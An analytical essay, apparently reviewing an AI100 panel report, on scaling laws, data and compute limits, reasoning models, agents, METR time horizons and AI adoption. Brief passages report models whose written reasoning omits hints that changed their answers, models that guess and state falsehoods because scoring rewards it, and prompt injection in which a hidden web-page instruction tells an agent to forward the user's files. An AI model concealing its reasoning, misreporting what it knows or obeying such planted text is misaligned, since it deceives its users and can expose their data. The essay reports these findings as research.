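Chinchilla shows why the panel's claim is hard to test. Under the corrected formula, a model of Gopher's size would need about 540 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, and so about 1.5 times Chinchilla's compute. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much compute a better method saves, and by that measure Chinchilla's advantage came from a better algorithm. But Chinchilla also used almost five times as much data as Gopher, and the panel counts more data as scaling.

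In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a wide uncertainty range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of nearly three each year. They concluded that growth in compute had contributed even more to model improvement than better algorithms had.

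A rough calculation supports them. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective, the combined gain is twelve- to fifteenfold a year. Because power laws depend on ratios, it makes sense to divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, which attributes 56% to 59% of the progress to compute. The panel can fairly call scaling the largest single cause, but on these numbers algorithms account for more than two-fifths of the progress.

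In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) question whether anyone can divide the credit. They started from an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify which innovations were responsible. They removed important innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others, which they assessed from published work, multiplied the gain by less than another ten, so the total was less than 100-fold.

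They found most of the missing gain by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, at several levels of compute. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending that trend to large models let them account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. The largest part of this estimate therefore depends on extrapolating well beyond their experiments. But they did measure the growing advantage, which means that an invention that helps a small model only a little can help a large one a great deal.

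This supports the panel's view that the transformer became revolutionary only with massive compute. The benefit of compute also depended on the transformer, because the same compute would have produced much less progress with an LSTM. When two causes multiply each other's effects, the result can't be divided into separate shares for each.

All these estimates also measure how well a model predicts text. They leave out instruction tuning and human feedback, which hardly improve prediction but helped turn GPT-3's successors into products that people wanted to use. This omission makes scaling look like a stronger explanation for AI going mainstream, the panel's subject, than it is.

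## Whether scaling is reaching its limits

If scaling caused most of the recent progress, anything that slows scaling could slow progress. The panel names two obstacles: good new data are scarce, and the compute for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, costs billions of dollars. The panel concludes that progress must increasingly come from sources other than scaling, but says it is impossible to predict whether the advances will continue or flatline.

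Scarce data and expensive compute would stop scaling only if the next large increase cost more than it was worth, or if nobody could get the data or chips at any price. A company will pay billions for a training run if it expects to earn more from the result.

### How much text is left

*Will We Run Out of Data?*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Epoch AI, estimated that the world's usable stock of public, human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes very low-quality text and allows for training on the same text several times. The paper projected that developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. The question is still open enough that Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index includes a section called "Will Models Run Out of Data?"

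A rough calculation gives a date in the middle of that range. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, 54 times as many as Grok 4 took. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a training run of that size would be possible about two and a half years after Grok 4, around the start of 2028.

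Companies that want small, cheap models could run out of training text sooner. At the ratio of training text to parameters that Meta chose for its smallest Llama 3 model, training a model with 160 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-3 has, would use the entire stock of text and take less compute than training Grok 4 did.

The Chinchilla formula shows why a shortage of text matters even to a company with unlimited compute. A bigger model reduces only the loss that comes from limited size. With the constants published in 2022, no increase in parameters would bring the loss below about 1.85 for a model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected constants put this limit at 1.89 and give the following limits for larger amounts of text:

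| Training text | Loss from limited data | Lowest loss at any model size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla) | 0.075 | 1.89 |
| 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3) | 0.032 | 1.85 |
| 300 trillion tokens (estimated stock) | 0.011 | 1.83 |

On these figures, running out of text would do little harm, since a developer who had used all of it could reduce average loss by only another 0.01 with an endless supply. But a small change in the average can include a lot of rare and valuable knowledge, as Chinchilla's exam results showed. The formula also comes from models with at most 16 billion parameters, so its second decimal place is not very reliable at 300 trillion tokens.

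### Repeated and synthetic data

Developers who run short of new text can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* in 2023, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as the same amount of new text, but the benefit of further passes faded. By their fitted formula, four passes over a trillion tokens help as much as about 3.7 trillion new tokens, and 16 passes help as much as about 10.6 trillion. The limit is about 16.4 trillion, however many passes are made.

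Another option is synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training other models. The risk is that rare patterns get lost. Suppose "hot rivet" makes up one in 5,000 of the phrases that start with "hot", and a model has learned this perfectly. If it writes 1,000 such phrases, there is an 82% chance that none of them mentions a rivet. A new model trained only on those phrases would learn that "rivet" never follows "hot". Shumailov and colleagues repeated this process over several generations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, and found that rare patterns disappeared first and that the text eventually turned into nonsense. However, they mostly replaced the human text with synthetic text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that this collapse did not occur when synthetic text was added to the human text.

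Synthetic data can add information if something other than the model checks it. A model might write 100 versions of a program, of which three pass a set of tests. The tests identify which three to keep, information the model may not have had when it wrote them. This works well in programming and mathematics, where answers are often easy to check. It works much less well in history or medicine, where no program can check whether a new paragraph is true.

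Developers can also get more out of the text they already have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer collections were made by covering more of the web and by extracting and filtering text better. At the largest scale they tried, better data gave the same benefit as 12 times more compute, while better model designs and training methods matched 3.7 times more.

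The experiment's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's total, and Patel and Han measured performance on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Experiments this small may also undervalue designs that, like the transformer, help large models more than small ones. Even so, the result weakens the argument that scarce text will slow progress. The number of good web pages may be close to its limit, but developers were still finding better ways to select from them in 2025. Better filtering of the same pages is also more like an improvement in algorithms than like scaling.

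### Chips, money and power

The panel's figure of billions of dollars per model is realistic. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would need about 350 million hours to do the 5 × 10²⁶ operations in Grok 4's training. At $2 an hour, renting the chip for that long would cost roughly $700 million. Finishing the training in 100 days would take about 145,000 chips and, with cooling and other equipment, about 0.2 gigawatts of power.

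The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It extends this example, assuming that training compute grows fivefold a year and that new chips do 40% more computation per dollar and per watt each year.

| Year | Operations | Cost | Power for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $0.7 billion | 0.2 GW |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | $2.5 billion | 0.7 GW |
| 2027 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | $9 billion | 2.6 GW |
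| 2028 | 6 × 10²⁸ | $32 billion | 9 GW |
| 2029 | 3 × 10²⁹ | $113 billion | 33 GW |

All the AI data centres in the world together had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The 2029 training run would need more than that for a single model. Developers could train for longer or use less precise arithmetic, which needs less energy, but at this rate of growth these measures would delay that level of demand by perhaps a year or two.

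Chip production is also growing fast, which does not suggest a supply crisis. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. But this growth is slower than in 2023, when sales grew about sixfold, and slower than growth in the compute used to train frontier language models, which Epoch AI says has been fivefold a year since 2020.

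Those two rates can't both continue for long. Based on the United Nations University's estimate of the world's AI chips, the 2026 run in the table would occupy about 4% of them for 100 days. If the compute for one run grows fivefold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year. It would reach about a third in 2029, and in 2031 one model would need more chips than exist. Companies would run short sooner, because none owns close to all the chips and they also need chips for inference and experiments.

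Growth in training compute will probably have to slow to nearer the growth rate of chip production, unless spending on chips starts rising faster again. Scaling would continue, but with smaller gains each year. By the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, fivefold annual growth in compute lowers the loss by about 8% a year, and 2.5-fold growth lowers it by 4% to 5%. Stanford HAI reports record spending on compute and infrastructure, which suggests that the companies still consider the gains worth the money.

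### Sara Hooker's case against scaling

Panel member Sara Hooker goes further than the panel. In her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, published before the AI100 report, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. She also thinks that adding compute is a poor use of data and money, both of which may run out.

Part of her evidence is that small new models often beat much larger old ones. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion and which a research institute in Abu Dhabi had released only the year before. Training Falcon took about five times as much compute as training Llama 3, even though it used 3.5 trillion tokens, less than a quarter as many.

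Hooker also points out that large networks are wasteful. Developers can often delete a large share of a network's parameters after training without hurting its performance much, which suggests that many of them were never needed to store what the network had learned. The network may need the extra parameters only because current training methods are so inefficient. It has to encounter a rare pattern many times before learning it, so teaching it more rare patterns requires a much larger network and much more repetition. On this view, diminishing returns are a flaw in the training method, and a better method might avoid them.

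Some of the most useful improvements take relatively little compute. Instruction tuning strongly supports Hooker's argument, since it helped InstructGPT beat a model more than a hundred times its size. She expects future gains to come from using more compute while a model answers, from synthetic data designed for a purpose, and from better ways for people and models to interact. She also blames the belief in scaling for pushing universities out of leading research and for making companies more secretive.

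The comparison between generations shows that Falcon was a poor use of compute, but it doesn't show that size had stopped helping. Meta trained 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on the same amount of text, and the larger one scored about 79% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with about 67% for the smaller. The smaller model also benefited from earlier scaling, because Meta used Llama 2 to help build the filters that selected its training text. If better methods help larger models more, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer, a company that discovers one has a reason to build a larger model with it.

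Hooker has a stake in the question because she co-founded Adaption Labs, a start-up betting on models that adapt efficiently rather than on size. The companies betting on scaling have far larger stakes.

### OpenAI's loss record

Twelve days after the panel published its report, OpenAI released a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually broadest stage of training. Almost nobody outside the company had seen this evidence before. It appears in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He argues that most other methods only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates, and he wants developers to use this measure as a shared basis for safety standards.

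Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

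Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Scaling laws predict that the decline will slow when compute grows at a steady rate, because each year removes a constant fraction of a shrinking loss, so something must have changed at OpenAI.

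In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the record as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued. He is right about 2026, but measured by loss, OpenAI's models seem to have improved little for almost three years after GPT-4. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, while the fitted line falls by only about 0.07 over the whole period from late 2022 to February 2026. People who said at the time that pretraining was stalling had a point, at least about OpenAI.

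In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI was simply catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI had solved its problems and could now apply everything it had learned in the meantime, using chips it already had. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

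The longer record gives this some support. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, lowering the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 takes about 200 times as much compute, counting better algorithms as extra compute. Over the roughly four years since GPT-3.5, that is less than fourfold growth a year, well below the twelve- to fifteenfold that earlier estimates of compute and algorithms imply together. By this estimate, OpenAI fell behind the trend and then partly caught up. But the exponent comes from web text and may be wrong for code, and the calculation ignores the floor below which loss can't fall, so it can't rule out a real acceleration.

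The test could also exaggerate the improvement. If earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the code in the sample, newer models may predict it well partly because they have learned from similar machine-written code. Results from other companies would help check this. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). That curve also falls over time. Anthropic presumably had no access to OpenAI's private code, so the levels of the two curves aren't directly comparable.

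### What this means for the panel's claim

The new evidence makes Constantin's headline about scaling "running out of road" look wrong. Pretraining had been improving quickly for about nine months when the report came out. Whether the evidence also counts against the panel depends on what produced the improvement.

Progress that came mostly from better algorithms and better data would fit the panel's forecast. Someone at METR, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research and development appears to come from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. Pachocki similarly thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, like the one AI has already brought about in mathematics.

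If it came mostly from a larger training run, as part of gw's explanation implies, the panel's position is harder to defend. OpenAI would have been slow to use the compute available, rather than held back by a limit on it. Either the data shortage would not have been severe, or the company would have found a way around it.

The panel was less successful with its claim, quoted by Smith, that constraints are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute". This describes 2024 and 2025 well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan likewise warns that pretraining loss doesn't capture anything a model gains at that stage. But in 2026 progress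 from pretraining revived while progress from reasoning continued. Longer reasoning can't explain the fall in OpenAI's pretraining losses, because it doesn't affect that measure.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. At the rate that Cotra and Denain measured, a model at 0.76 is about five months from the middle of that range. Reaching it on schedule would show that pretraining is still improving, but not whether the panel was right about the reason. To judge the reason, outsiders would need to know how much compute and what data OpenAI used for each of its models.

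## Reasoning models, agents and what they still get wrong

OpenAI's loss record covers only pretraining, but much of the improvement in models between 2024 and 2026 came from later stages. Developers trained models to reason and let them use more computation for each answer (inference-time compute). The AI100 panel describes this shift in its first takeaway.

### Writing down the steps

A transformer does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, whether the question is 2 + 2 or a hard algebra problem. If it answers immediately, it must do all the work in one pass through its layers, but writing intermediate steps spreads the work over many passes, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it can break the problem into easier steps by writing 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408.

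Jason Wei and colleagues at Google measured the effect in 2022 by giving PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, school math word problems with eight solved examples in the prompt. PaLM solved 18% of the problems when the examples contained only final answers, and 57% when they also contained the steps. Its parameters were the same both times, so PaLM already had the ability but did not use it when answering directly. Only large models improved, because the steps that small models wrote were fluent but illogical.

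The steps a reasoning model writes out are not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

### Trying many times

A model can reach different answers when it attempts the same problem repeatedly. The simplest way to choose among them is to take the most common one. Another Google team did this with PaLM, using 40 attempts at each school problem, and raised its score from 57% to 74%.

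Voting across a model's attempts works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and makes its most frequent mistake 25% of the time, the right answer nearly always wins with enough attempts. If the model is right 30% of the time and makes one particular mistake 35% of the time, extra attempts make it nearly certain that the wrong answer wins.

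On harder problems, correct answers are often a small share of a model's attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). But on average only two or three of the 50 answers are correct, and a user who picks one at random still has a 5% chance of getting a correct answer. The extra attempts help only if a person or a program can recognise a correct answer.

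A perfect checker, such as a program that verifies a formal proof, turns the whole 92% into solved problems. An imperfect checker loses much of that benefit. If a checker accepts every correct answer and also 2% of the wrong ones, about 72% of the answers it accepts are right. If it accepts 10% of the wrong ones, that share falls to 34%.

OpenAI had this problem in 2021, when it trained a second network to grade a model's solutions to school problems. Results improved up to about 400 attempts per problem and then got worse, because extra attempts made it more likely that a wrong solution would get a high grade. A Stanford-led team found a similar gap in 2024. With 10,000 attempts per problem, a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer for 98% of a set of competition problems, up from 83% with 100 attempts. The best automatic method of choosing among the answers stayed at around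 41% correct.

For repeated attempts to help, the 5% success rate also has to apply to each individual problem. A model that always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the other 19 has the same average, but 50 attempts at each problem would not increase the number it solves.

### DeepSeek-R1

Reinforcement learning can train a model to succeed often at tasks where it used to succeed rarely. InstructGPT's reward came from a network that predicted human preferences. For mathematics and programming, a simple program can supply the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests.

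OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in September 2024 but kept its method secret. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own model, DeepSeek-R1, and published a detailed description of how it was trained. R1 was built from DeepSeek-V3, a pretrained network with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them for each token.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero, with no human examples of reasoning at all. For each question the model wrote a group of 16 answers. A program rewarded correct answers and the use of a fixed format, with the reasoning in one place and the answer in another. The algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

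advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens 44% of the time at a 5% success rate, so the difficulty of the training problems matters a lot.

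R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. The model had begun to recheck its work and try other approaches, because doing so led to correct answers more often.

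R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the final R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning with a small reward for sticking to one language. It then trained on about 800,000 selected examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The company compared R1 with the ordinary assistant it had built on the same pretrained network:

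| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0% | 63.7% |

The gains were largest where a program could check the answers during training. Factual recall hardly improved in English and got worse in Chinese. DeepSeek attributed the decline to safety training that made the model refuse some questions.

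Smaller models could learn much of this ability from larger ones. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's written solutions scored 72.6% on AIME, while a model of that size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored only 47.0%. This supports the panel's expectation that smaller models will matter more, although this method requires a large model to be built first.

Researchers disagree about whether this training creates new abilities. A team at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the same models without it solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. On this evidence, training mostly raises the chance that a model produces an answer it could already find, for example from 5% to 80%. The team studied fairly small models, however. The disagreement also matters less in practice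 than it seems to, because nobody will ever see a base model find a proof that would take it a billion attempts.

### Scaling by another route

Reasoning models still depend on compute. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published charts in which accuracy on AIME rose steadily each time the compute used for reinforcement learning or for answering was multiplied. Pretraining follows the same pattern, with diminishing returns to each extra operation.

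A model with a trillion parameters needs about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 300-token answer, and about 100 times as many if it first reasons for 30,000 tokens. A billion of these longer answers take as much compute as training the model on ten trillion tokens. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of an industry talk, adds that agents can take 20 to 100 turns on a single task. The speaker also said that better chips, more efficient software and smaller models are pushing costs down.

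Inference-time compute can only partly substitute for model size. Researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind found in 2024 that a small model with extra time could beat one 14 times larger on problems where the small model already had some success. On the hardest problems, where the small model couldn't get close to an answer, more time didn't help and extra pretraining was the better use of compute.

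Reinforcement learning was cheap at first. DeepSeek put the rental cost of R1's training at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the pretrained V3. At those prices, a company could do ten times as much reinforcement learning while spending only 45% more in total. Once reinforcement learning takes half the budget, the same tenfold increase multiplies total spending by more than five. Six months after R1, much of Grok 4's training compute was already going to reinforcement learning.

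The panel names two constraints, a shortage of data and a shortage of compute. The move to reasoning eases the data shortage, because problems with a checker can replace human text, but it does nothing about the compute shortage and may make it worse.

### How agents work

An agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. Suppose a user asks one to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout page. The model receives the request along with descriptions of its tools, and writes a command to search the code. Ordinary software around the model, called a harness, runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes a change and a command to run the tests. Two tests fail, so the harness adds the error messages to the input, and the model tries another change. The loop continues until the tests pass or the harness stops it.

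The model's parameters don't change during any of this. Its memory is the text accumulated so far, which can grow longer than the model can process. Harnesses deal with this by summarising older parts or letting the model keep notes in files.

Small error rates compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't repair mistakes, finishes 20 steps without an error 82% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. If it catches and fixes half of its errors, the 100-step figure rises to 61%. Feedback that helps agents catch errors is therefore very useful, and agents have done best in programming, where tests and error messages provide it at almost every step.

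The harness can matter as much as the model. *Nvidia's open harness moves the frontier to everyone* (Linford, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public part of ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100% by changing only the harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. Developers can tune a harness to the public games, so a perfect score on them doesn't guarantee a perfect score on hidden ones. Still, an agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, and a low score may reflect a bad harness.

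### How long a task an agent can finish

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they complete. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had agents attempt the same ones. It then fitted a curve for how the chance of success falls as the human time rises, and took the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, which is usually much shorter than the human time.

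In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the horizon, compared with seven months in METR's first estimate.

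A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. The forum post *METR time horizons* had found the same rate in early 2026 and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. The reasoning was sound, since that training had used little compute at first, but the slowdown hadn't happened by November.

Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces these values from METR's earlier data, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

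| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The range for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had run short of hard tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). With few long tasks in the set, small statistical choices also affect the results more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake that had inflated recent horizons. Correcting it cut some of them by 20%, which is little more than a month of progress at the current pace.

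METR has also changed its tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most results fell within the earlier confidence intervals. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. METR estimated how long people would need for these tasks, so the longest horizons depend partly on the accuracy of those estimates.

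A 50% chance of success is also too low for most work. In the table, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 12-hour tasks half the time but reached an 80% success rate only on 70-minute tasks. On the kind of curve METR uses, each halving of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. Reaching 95% would therefore require halving the 12-hour length about seven times, to around five minutes.

That last step may not be justified. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the growth of 2023 and 2024, when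 the best models were passing through that range, look less impressive, but it doesn't account for the growth since then.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* first criticizes the tasks as unrealistic. Most have clear instructions and a result that a program can score, while much real work has neither. In August 2025, METR tested this difference by giving 18 tasks from real software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the automatic tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was good enough to use without further work, often because the agent's own tests or documentation were missing or poor.

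For the November update, METR added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results fit the pattern in DeepSeek's table, where models improve fastest on tasks with checkable answers.

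### The panel's reservations

The panel describes progress but considers AI's abilities uneven, citing factual errors and weaknesses in common sense, planning and robustness.

Researchers call AI's uneven abilities the "jagged frontier", a term that VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* credits to Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School. The best-known recent example comes from Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, which contrasts AI's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with its results on a test of reading analog clocks. The top model read 50.1% of the clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people.

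The clock figure dates from April 2026 at the latest, and it was already out of date as a measure of what models can't do. When ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, came out in September 2025, the best model scored about 13%. The weakness has shrunk so fast that it is poor evidence of a permanent limit. It is better evidence that nobody can predict from a model's hardest achievements which simple tasks it will fail.

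VentureBeat's headline about agents failing one attempt in three also needs careful reading. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says the best agent in 2025 scored 66.3% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. People score about 72%, so they also fail more than a quarter of the tasks. In March 2026, a month before the Index came out, OpenAI reported a score of 75% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version of the test.

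Factual errors have been harder to fix, partly because of how developers score models. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by admitting it doesn't know. If wrong answers lost a point, guessing would lose 0.4 points on average. OpenAI researchers made this argument in 2025, and it applies equally to reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. That year the company's o3 model gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, twice the rate of the older o1. Agents that can search the web avoid many such errors, but they can still rely on a bad source or misreport what they find.

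The panel's criticism of models' common sense has held up less well. Models used to struggle with questions about physical common sense, such as what happens to a glass that rolls off a table, but they now get most of them right. ARC-AGI-3 tests the harder skill of working out an unfamiliar situation without instructions. The best models scored below 1% on its hidden games in March 2026. Claude Opus 5's results five months later suggest fast improvement there too, although they aren't directly comparable because they were on the public games.

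Planning has improved at least as much. In 2024, researchers at Arizona State University tested models on stacking blocks into a required arrangement. The best ordinary language model solved 63% of the problems, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 98%. When the researchers disguised the same problems with meaningless names, the ordinary models fell below 5% and o1-preview fell to 53%. The change of names would not have affected a planner that fully understood the problems. Two years later, agents carry out software projects that take people a week, which requires some ability to plan. METR's judgement tasks show that they are still weak at deciding which project is worth doing.

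The reservation about robustness holds up best. Reasoning has made models more robust in some ways. When Apple's researchers added an irrelevant remark to school mathematics problems in 2024, such as that some of the fruit was smaller than average, the worst-affected model's accuracy fell by 65 percentage points and o1-preview's fell by 17. Agents have brought a more dangerous form of this problem, because they read web pages and emails that strangers wrote. An attacker can hide an instruction in a page, such as one to forward the user's files, and the agent may follow it. The user's request and the attacker's text reach the model as tokens in the same sequence. Training makes the model more likely to ignore the attacker, but the design of a transformer doesn't guarantee that it will.

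## Mainstream use and the missing economic returns

Many people use generative AI despite these weaknesses. In a statement quoted by Constantin on the change since 2021, Wooldridge puts the number of users in the "millions", which is an understatement because the number is well over a billion. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), which announced his talk on the report, describes generative AI as "used daily by a substantial share of the world's population". This is harder to check because the main figures from OpenAI and Google are weekly and monthly.

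### What counts as mainstream

"Mainstream" use of generative AI could mean that many people have tried it, including someone who asked ChatGPT for a poem in 2023 and never went back. It could also mean that many people use it daily, or only weekly, like someone who asks for a recipe every Sunday. If it means that many organisations use AI, it includes a bank whose marketing department drafts emails with a chatbot, even if nobody who decides on loans ever touches it. It could also mean that companies rely on AI for core work, so that losing it would force them to stop or reorganise part of their business.

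The evidence for weekly use is strong. OpenAI said in its September *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two figures can't be added together because many people use both products, and a monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month.

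Daily use has to be estimated from weekly figures. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), which draws on OpenAI's data, reports about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million weekly users. That average of about 26 messages per user suggests that many people use ChatGPT every day, although a minority of heavy users could account for most of the messages. If half of OpenAI's weekly users are active on a given day, they make up about 7% of the world's population. That is a lot of people for a four-year-old product, though whether it is a "substantial share" is a matter of judgment.

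The most quoted adoption figure, from Stanford HAI, is that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It is unclear which population this means, but it can't be the world's, since 53% of that is about 4.4 billion people. The figure also can't be typical of the countries in the AI Index's own ranking. The United States is 24th with 28.3%, and the Index singles out the United Arab Emirates, with 54%, for having more users than its income would predict.

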